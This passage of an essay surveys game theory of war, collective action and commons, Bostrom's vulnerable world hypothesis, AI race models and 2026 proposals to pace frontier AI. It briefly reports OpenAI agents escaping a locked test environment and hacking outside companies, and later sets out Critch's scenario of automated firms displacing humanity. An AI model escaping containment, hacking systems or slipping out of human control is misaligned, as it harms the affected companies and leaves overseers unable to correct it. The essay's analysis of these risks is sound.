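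A can't solve this by asking B, because even if war would cost B $45, B does best to claim that it would cost only $5, so A learns nothing from the answer. A warning is more credible if giving it would hurt a bluffer. States can mobilise troops, sign alliances, or make public threats that would embarrass their leaders at home if they backed down. But many of these signals are convincing precisely because they make war more likely.

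German leaders received direct warnings in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would not accept military action against Serbia. But three days earlier the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing.

Ten years before that, the Russians had misjudged Japan. They thought they would almost certainly win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It couldn't prove this to the Russians without explaining how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder.

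Better negotiating procedures can't remove the problem entirely. As Medema explains, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller of an indivisible good each have private information, in general no procedure guarantees an efficient result. The buyer and seller will sometimes miss a sale that would have benefited both.

Secrets about strength and resolve explain why wars start better than why they last. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. Powell cites Fearon's later finding that after a few years both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve. Powell also doubts that uncertainty explains Britain's decision to fight Germany in 1939. British leaders made concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted, and turned to war as they became convinced that they couldn't accept what would satisfy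 him. Gartzke (1999) objects in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular crisis ended in war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides with no secrets from each other still face a commitment problem if one of them can't bind itself to keep an agreement it would gain by making. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeating the game can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help here because a dead player can't retaliate.

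States face the same problem if attacking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose that whoever strikes first in the $100 dispute wins three times in four. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side, so neither will accept less than that to keep the peace, and $100 isn't enough to give both $55. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed that striking first gave a great advantage, but they had already been at peace with the same weapons. A smaller advantage still narrows the bargaining range, which leaves less room for bluffs and mistakes.

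Changes in power seem to matter more often. Imagine that A and B share a canal that will earn $100 a year for ten years, and that the winner of a war would keep all the remaining revenue. B has a 70% chance of winning this year, but A is growing, so B's chance will be only 30% from next year. A war would cost each side $50.

If B attacks now, it can expect $650. If it waits, A can give it the whole $100 this year, but from next year A can limit B to $220 over the remaining nine years, which is all B could then expect from a war. B would get $320 at most by waiting, so it attacks. Both would have preferred a treaty that gave B $70 a year, because B would get $700 instead of $650 and A would get $300 instead of $250. But B has no reason to believe A would keep to the treaty, because within a year A will be able to demand more.

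B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not an attack by A. Fearon thinks this kind of fear made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, when Russian military power was growing quickly. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to the promise later. An arms race can also be a commitment problem, if both sides would be willing to stop but neither can trust the other to do so.

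Concessions can shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought Leningrad's defence required them. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and this led to a war that Fearon says both sides clearly wished to avoid.

### A die in place of a war

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war between rational states, but doubts that it often does. Rivals can usually add money or concessions on other issues to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

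States can replace a war with a lottery only if something makes the loser accept the result. Suppose country A would have a 90% chance of winning a war against country B, at a cost of $1 trillion to each side. They could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A take over B unless it shows a ten. This would give them the same odds and save each side $1 trillion. But if A loses the roll, it can still attack, and it will if a 90% chance of conquering B is worth more to it than $1 trillion. B's chance of defeat would then be 99%, with 90% from the roll and another 9% from the war that follows if B wins the roll. Fighting at the start gives B a 10% chance of survival instead of 1%, so if B cares mainly about survival, it will refuse to roll.

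Paying B to give up its one-in-ten chance doesn't solve this, because A could seize the money once it had taken over. A could disarm before the roll, but then B would have no reason to accept a loss.

Powell concludes that wars over indivisible prizes are caused by a commitment problem rather than by the indivisibility itself. Because fighting harms both sides, there are always agreements that both would prefer to it, even when they can't split the prize, but they have no way to commit themselves to one.

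### Large groups and shared goods

Larger groups have a further difficulty, which the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose that a $100 repair to a shared road would bring its users $500 in benefits. If four neighbours share the road equally, each gains $125, so any of them would pay for the whole repair. If a hundred households share it, each gains $5, so none would. Each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows, so large groups tend to supply too little of whatever everyone can use without paying.

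Suppose a village of 100 households needs a flood wall that costs $1,440 and is worth $100 to each household. On Coase's reasoning, the households should meet and agree to split the bill. Dixit and Olson (1997) reply, in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, that people also choose whether to come to the meeting. Fifteen households can build the wall at a profit, but fourteen can't. If exactly fifteen attend, each gains $4, and none wants to leave because the wall would then not be built. If more than fifteen attend, any one of them could stay at home and get the wall for nothing. Now suppose that attending means giving up an evening that each household values at $5. Even the fifteen would then lose by going, so nobody goes, and the village forgoes $10,000 in benefits to save $1,440 and some evenings.

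The numbers here are invented, but Dixit and Olson also find that very small costs can prevent the efficient outcome. Real people seem to do somewhat better. In the experiment in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, the players fell short of full efficiency, but the freedom not to participate did less damage than Dixit and Olson had predicted.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made a related argument about shared resources in 1968. If one fisher holds back and the others don't, that fisher loses the catch and the fish still aren't saved, so everyone overfishes. Hardin thought only the state could prevent this, either by managing the resource or by enforcing private property. Dietz and Ostrom (2002) answer in *The Drama of the Commons* that his conclusion depends on assumptions about people's motives, the rules they live under and the resource itself. The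 political scientist Elinor Ostrom had spent years collecting cases where those assumptions fail. Ostrom and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Commons* that people have organised themselves to manage shared resources for thousands of years.

### The fishers of Alanya

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses one of Ostrom's cases, the Turkish fishing community of Alanya, as an example of cooperation without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers agreed to limit the number of licences. They divided the water into numbered locations, far enough apart that their nets didn't interfere. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting location and then moved one location over every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers watched for cheating and enforced the rules themselves.

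This lottery worked without anyone to make the losers comply. Kaivanto (2018) analyses lotteries for fishing sites as correlated equilibria, in which a random draw gives each player an instruction, and each does best to follow it as long as the others do. A fisher who drew a poor location had little to gain by sailing to a better one, because the fisher assigned to it that day would already be there and have good reason to object, and because everyone got a turn at the better locations soon anyway. Country A in the die example has much more to gain by ignoring the result.

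Several conditions helped the fishers. There were few enough of them to watch each other, they met every day, and the victim of a single violation lost no more than a day's catch. They could also keep newcomers out. They did their own policing, but they lived under a government and left a copy of their agreement with the mayor and the local gendarmes. The state played a larger role at another Turkish fishery, the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon. According to the SES Library, a collection of case studies, a cooperative there patrols its own boundaries, but Turkish law gives it the exclusive right to the fish.

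Only some of these conditions hold among states. The world's roughly two hundred states are few enough to negotiate with one another, and they expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely. But states can hide weapons programmes far more easily than a fisher can hide a boat, they have no equivalent of the mayor with whom to leave the agreement, and one violation may be enough to destroy the victim. Ostrom's cases are therefore better evidence about managing fish stocks and pollution than about preventing surprise attacks.

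The best global example is the agreement to limit chlorofluorocarbons, ozone-damaging chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Each country got the full benefit of using them and bore only a small part of the harm. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments nevertheless agreed to cut production, and every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty. Assadi cites the campaign as a success achieved without a world government.

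The treaty restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, which discourages countries from staying out, much as the gang's penalty discouraged the two prisoners from confessing. Richer members also help poorer ones pay for substitutes. The problem was easier than most because relatively few companies made the chemicals, and a country that cheated for a few years would do some damage to the others but couldn't conquer them. The ozone agreement therefore shows that nearly two hundred states can solve a collective action problem without a world government, but it is weak evidence that they could solve one in which cheating brings an immediate and permanent advantage.

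### Would more intelligent agents do better?

Assadi separates failures of rationality from obstacles that perfectly rational agents would also face. The leaders of Germany, Russia and Austria might not have fought in 1914 if they had understood that they were starting a total war. Leaders also lose their tempers and can fail at complicated negotiations. More intelligent and level-headed agents should make fewer of these mistakes.

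Such mistakes may account for many wars. When two general staffs look at the same facts and both expect to win, Fearon attributes the disagreement to the limits of human reasoning. He notes that a rational leader who meets unexpected resistance in a crisis should suspect that the enemy is stronger than he thought. Leaders often revise their opinion of an enemy's willingness to fight, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which such resistance had led one to revise his estimate of the enemy's strength. He suggests that limited reasoning may cause more disagreements about who would win than military secrets do.

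Intelligence alone wouldn't solve the other problems. In the $100 dispute, A takes a 50% risk of war because it has calculated correctly, and a cleverer B would be better at bluffing. Easier communication might not help either because, as Medema observes, it also makes threats easier to make.

Foresight can even make things worse. In the canal example, B attacks because it correctly predicts what A will demand next year. A short-sighted B would take the $100 and keep the peace for the moment. The villagers who stay at home have also reasoned correctly, and the people in the experiment did better than the theory predicted for perfectly rational players.

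To remove these obstacles, agents would need a way to prove what they know without giving away their secrets, and a way to make promises they can't later break. Superintelligent agents might have both, but that would depend on the available technology as well as on how well they reason.

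## Arms races and dangerous inventions

Agents that can't make binding promises can destroy themselves without any outside rival, and how easily depends on what they know how to build. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

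The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough to build one. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government could have closed its physics departments, but scientists abroad would have made the same discovery, and police could not have confiscated all the world's glass.

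The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
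- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially when states think their security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many follow their own interests, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it's false.

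### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes", made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by causing mass destruction | "Safe first strike", a nuclear attack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little harm | "Worse global warming", with a rise of 15 or 20°C |
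| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

Easy nukes would be dangerous because the population is so large. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. Threats of punishment would not deter them, and if each destroyed one city, civilisation would not survive. Bostrom suggests that halving the residual by making people kinder might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because a new weapon might be so destructive that one user would be enough.

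Even states with ordinary motives could have reason to launch a nuclear first strike if it were safe. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could find all of the other's submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had good reason to attack first, as in Fearon's first-strike problem but with much higher stakes.

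In a scenario Bostrom calls "worse global warming", no single polluter has a significant effect on the outcome. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity.

Hidden risks are different because a united world would run them too. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one isotope of lithium. In 1942 Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The calculations that ruled this out were correct, but if they had been wrong, as the 1954 prediction was, the first nuclear test would have ended life on Earth. Bostrom counts a disaster as Type 0 only if well-coordinated actors would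 also have gone ahead, so this part of his hypothesis gives no reason to think disunity is dangerous.

### Watching individuals and governing states

If nuclear weapons were easy to build, states would have to catch anyone who started to build one. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

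That system wouldn't prevent a safe first strike, because a government that watches all its citizens can still attack another country. The system might even make war worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on those states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. To prevent such a strike, the world would need an authority that could forbid states to use the weapon and inspect them for compliance.

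Some dangers would require governments both to monitor their citizens and to reach agreements with each other. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would put everyone else at risk. Global warming mostly requires agreement between states, since dangerous emissions take time to build up and governments can punish polluters afterwards.

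Bostrom lists several ways the remedy could go badly. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an experiment that could reveal a better way. That could itself be an existential catastrophe, so the remedy might exchange one existential risk for another. Bostrom doesn't say which risk is larger. He claims only that the hypothesis adds a reason for surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. Harsh policing might also radicalise people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual.

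Establishing such an authority would also be difficult. Bostrom points out that the superpowers could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by scrapping most of their nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. A global authority would require states to agree to much more than that, without being sure how it would use its power. Bostrom notes that it would suffice for his purposes if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. That would make agreement unnecessary, but other states would resist it, and the attempt could set off the kind of arms race it was meant to prevent.

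Bostrom argues against waiting until a specific danger appears, because a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, while a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow. He suggests building the system in advance and barely using it, though a later government could use it for its own purposes. Narrower measures are easier to justify for dangers that people can already foresee. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA to order, so that nobody else needed the machines. The Panopticon is needed only for a weapon that is cheap, very destructive and unexpected, and nobody knows how likely such a weapon is.

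### A race in which safety costs time

Bostrom extends Teller's worry to a hypothetical case in which the calculations had shown a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and ruling it out would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler wouldn't wait.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of choice mathematically, with *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

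- Each team has a capability *c*, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

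When *μ* is high, the outcome of the race depends on skill, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level.

In a race between five teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, where no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each has a one in five chance of winning if all take full precautions. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises that chance by 0.01/*μ*, or 0.005, which adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. In the fifth of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, which subtracts 0.002. All the teams therefore cut their safety. As safety *s* falls, winning becomes less valuable, so the gain from a further cut of 0.01 shrinks to 0.005*s*. The gain equals the loss when *s* reaches 0.4, at which point the winner has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

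With only two teams, each would have won half the time anyway, so the same cut loses it 0.005. That cancels the benefit, so both teams keep full precautions. In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, the equilibrium level of safety is *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. More teams and more enmity therefore raise the risk. Halving the enmity between the five teams would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

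Knowledge makes things worse. With the same values of *e* and *μ*, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team knows every team's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

When two teams know only their own capabilities, each sets its safety at half its capability, because a weak team has little chance of winning unless it cuts safety. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, and the risk is one in three.

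When everyone knows everything, the risk depends on how close the race is. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and the other team's is 1.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the other team could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.3. The other team would accept a 30% chance of success because losing is worth nothing to a team with *e* = 1. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.4, the gap between the two teams' capabilities.

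Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance is always the safest of these conditions, but their other results have exceptions. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the risk is 42% if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because it's less likely that all five are weak enough to gamble.

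### When fear of disaster helps

The model includes a racer's fear of disaster, since a team gets nothing if its AI goes wrong, but it omits any way for the teams to stop. Suppose two equally capable teams with *e* = 0.5 could either wait until their AI is completely safe or race ahead at a lower safety level *s*. If both wait, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.5, for an average of 0.75. A team that races alone wins and gets *s* on average, so it gains by racing only if *s* is above 0.75.

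If racing carries more than a 25% risk of disaster, each team does best to wait as long as the other waits. But if the other races, joining in is worth 0.75*s* and holding back only 0.5*s*, so each team does best to race too. This makes the race a stag hunt. With *e* = 1, the race is a stag hunt only if the risk exceeds 50%, so hostile teams must believe the technology is more dangerous before they will wait for each other.

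Developers also have to believe in the risk. The blogger act65 (2025) argues in *Why AGI is not like climate change* that developers will remain in a prisoner's dilemma while each thinks it can win the race and keep control of what it builds. Overfishing eventually makes cheating less profitable because there are fewer fish to catch, whereas a lead in AI may grow with use. On this account, developers' incentives would change only if all of them saw and accepted evidence that powerful systems escape their makers' control.

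The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* objects that developers may need some kinds of safety to make a system work at all, and suggests adding a government regulator. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks safety can help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that this happens but replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. The harm from encouraging them outweighs the benefit if the safety practices they copy aren't good enough.

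### The attempts to slow down in 2026

Employees of the leading AI developers described their own position in similar terms in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of several developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among the signatories (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories feared that AI systems that automate AI research would improve faster than anyone could learn to control them. They said nobody was slowing down because of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

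Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same diagnosis in its headline. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing down, but it didn't call for a pause. Technical tools could let developers check on one another, which would reduce the problem of private information, and governance could help with the commitment problem, but the signatories didn't supply these tools themselves.

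Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, is more specific. He wants legislation that requires risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and some way to pace the whole frontier. The evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees. They would address the problem of private information, because rivals could believe their reports more easily than a company's own assurances. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. This addresses the commitment problem, because a company loses less by waiting if the law makes its competitors wait too.

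According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has also acted alone, adopting a 14-day waiting period and delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. These steps are more convincing than a statement because they slow the company down. But 14 days is far less than Amodei would require by law, as one would expect if competition limits how cautious a company can be on its own.

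A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, although his earlier plan, from September, included international coordination with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take. The United States could use its lead to slow down alone if a year or two were enough, but it would need an agreement with China if the research took ten.

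In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed their own evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested basing a limit on a language model's loss. Developers first train a model to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Each developer would commit not to let its models' loss fall below an agreed level until its ability to monitor AI reached a particular milestone. A shared number would help developers agree on where to stop, a problem they would face even if they all wanted to stop. Pachocki repeated the idea in an interview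 published on 7 December, saying "We must establish a stopping point".

Developers might reach such a limit quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach a limit set 0.05 below the present loss in less than four months, rather than the more than two years it would have taken at the old rate.

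Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, a 2026 article in The Rupture Brief. Kaplan warned that a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

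Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't check the numbers or compare them directly. Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan supports embedded evaluators. Kaplan's reply therefore addresses private information and makes an agreement harder to evade, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep to it.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors where it stood. In the race model, two bitter rivals run a higher risk if they can see each other's capabilities, so companies that share this information and then fail to agree could end up in a more dangerous race. Evaluators might avoid some of the danger by reporting only whether a company had crossed a limit, not how far ahead it was.

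In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that serve its own interests. The accusation is somewhat plausible for audits and embedded evaluators, which small companies may find harder to afford than Anthropic does. It is less plausible for a limit on capability, which would bind the leading companies first and give the others time to catch up. Amodei also wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness and to let individual states pass stricter laws, neither of which would protect Anthropic. Even a rule that benefits the companies that proposed it could reduce the risk of disaster.

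## Futures that competition produces and nobody chooses

Developers who race to build powerful AI can name the disaster they fear. But competition can also change a society so slowly that no single disaster occurs and nobody ever decides to make the change. Most writers who worry about this assume that whatever competes best will eventually crowd out what people value.

### Space colonists, digital minds and Moloch

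Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonists spreading from star to star. Because nothing travels faster than light, the colonists at the frontier always descend from those who moved on fastest. If a group stops to enjoy a planet or saves resources for later, others reach the next stars first. Suppose that in each generation one group puts half its resources into ships and founds two new colonies for every old one, while another puts in everything and founds four. After ten generations, the first group has about a thousand colonies at the frontier and the second about a million. These numbers are invented, but they show why Hanson could predict how colonists would behave without knowing what they originally wanted, since those who put expansion first would end up at the frontier even if they were rare at the start.

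Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) applies similar reasoning to minds. It describes ways evolution could go on producing complex, intelligent systems while eliminating everything humans care about, contrary to the common assumption that evolution leads towards higher and more worthwhile forms of life. Minds that ran on computers could copy themselves and hand parts of their thinking to specialised programs, and those that kept only the profitable parts would outcompete the rest. Play, humour and perhaps consciousness might disappear, leaving a productive economy that benefits nobody. Bostrom thought that in some circumstances only a singleton could prevent this.

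The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the idea much more general in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He collected more than a dozen cases, including arms races and overpopulation, and argued that they share a structure. Competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who do so prosper and the others have to follow, until everyone has given it up and nobody is ahead. In one example, rats on an island with plenty of food spend their spare time making art. Once the island fills up, the rats that give up art to find food and raise more young gradually replace the artists.

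Alexander named this pattern after Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He found in the poem the question "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" and used Moloch as the answer because no person or group perpetuates it. He wrote that spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the need for firms to please customers and politicians to please voters hold the process back. He feared that technology would weaken most of these restraints.

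### Evolutionary futures

In what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, "the world develops in a direction that almost no one would have chosen" because of competition. The difference from what people would have chosen has to be large and lasting. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied doesn't count, because the parties chose it. Competition that people set up on purpose, such as markets and elections, doesn't count either. Assadi also excludes near-term extinction, since otherwise nearly every existential risk would qualify.

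Assadi's historical case is the spread of farming. Farmers could get more food from the same area than hunter-gatherers could, so their populations grew larger, and they tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, until nearly everyone lived by it. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, so most people would probably not have chosen to farm. Assadi points out that nobody was in a position to choose for humanity, so farming wasn't really a mistake, although the writer Jared Diamond called it "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi presents this account as only a plausible interpretation of the evidence.

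Assadi gives two reasons why a future produced by competition might not be temporary, even though the industrial revolution later transformed farming societies. If technology eventually stops advancing, the practices that are most competitive at that point may remain so indefinitely. Competition may also change what people (or digital minds) want, so if they later get a chance to choose their future, they will choose according to the new values.

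Assadi argues that any one of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government.** It could ban practices that give an advantage but take the world somewhere people don't want to go. The largest human groups have grown from bands to superpowers, which suggests that a world government is possible, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. It would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape most of the time the Earth has left.
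- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Separate states could agree to hold back, as they did with ozone-damaging chemicals. To make promises more credible, they could deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they broke the agreement. Agreement would also be easier if their values converged. Some political disputes may really be about which policies work, and better social science could settle those.
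- **Strong defensive advantage.** A group that nobody can conquer can ignore its competitors. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there didn't have to compete with farmers. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can reach another.

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without any of these. If that is right, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

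P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

He doesn't put numbers on these. If they were, for illustration, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the result would be 21%. That figure leaves out the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first. If that chance were 20%, the bound would fall to about 17%.

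The conditional probabilities are easy to get wrong. The distrust that prevents a world government would probably also make treaties harder, and a divided world that can't agree on treaties may be one in which attack is easy. Someone who overlooks these links and thinks each safeguard is 80% likely might multiply 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 and get less than 1%. If the second and third figures are 0.5 instead, the bound is 5%.

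The bound also depends on the assumption that an evolutionary future is certain without these safeguards. Competition might lead somewhere that most people would have chosen anyway, and by Assadi's definition that wouldn't be an evolutionary future. If there were a one in four chance of this, the 21% would fall to about 16%.

### Would an unchosen future be bad?

Assadi defines the outcome without judging whether it is good, and he leaves that question for later work. Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. Assadi thinks this could happen even if life remained pleasant. The best possible future may be many times better than a merely good one, and there is no reason to expect the most competitive arrangement to be the best. But evolution and competition produced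 much of the present world, which contains many good things. Writers who have imagined the same competitive future in detail disagree about whether life in it would be worth living.

Farming can support either view. It was bad for the early farmers, but most people alive today are richer, healthier and longer-lived than almost anyone before them, which would not have happened if everyone had kept foraging. However, the people who now judge the change to have been good are the farmers' descendants, and the foragers might have disagreed. It also took about ten thousand years for most people to be better off.

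Even if value erosion would be a catastrophe, trying to prevent it may not be worthwhile. Assadi notes that people worry about it most when they think leaders have little power to shape history, but if leaders have little power, deliberate efforts to stop it will probably fail. A world government would also carry the risk of tyranny that Bostrom raised.

### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how AI could lead to human extinction by this route. Companies start using AI software to advise their managers, and then let it manage staff directly. Firms that are slow to automate lose business, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and even replaces some chief executives. The automated firms trade more and more with each other in materials, construction and robots, until they no longer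 need anything from anyone else. Critch calls this network the production web.

Each firm in the web pursues something close to maximum production in its own industry. People receive plenty of cheap goods, so it's hard to prove in court that the firms are doing harm. Regulators can't keep up with the transactions. By the time everyone agrees that the firms aren't serving humanity, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

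Critch tells the story several ways. Engineers' jobs disappear before managers' jobs in one version, and in another the banks automate instead of being left behind. Every version ends the same way because faster-producing firms keep displacing slower ones. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. An example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave it. Critch infers that fixing or shutting down a particular AI system might not help much, and that people should also try to reduce the pressure to compete.

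One commenter doubted that real economies are this efficient. Large firms can survive for a long time without adopting the best methods, and customers may object to automation. Both would slow the process, but they would prevent it only if the slower firms never faced a serious competitor.

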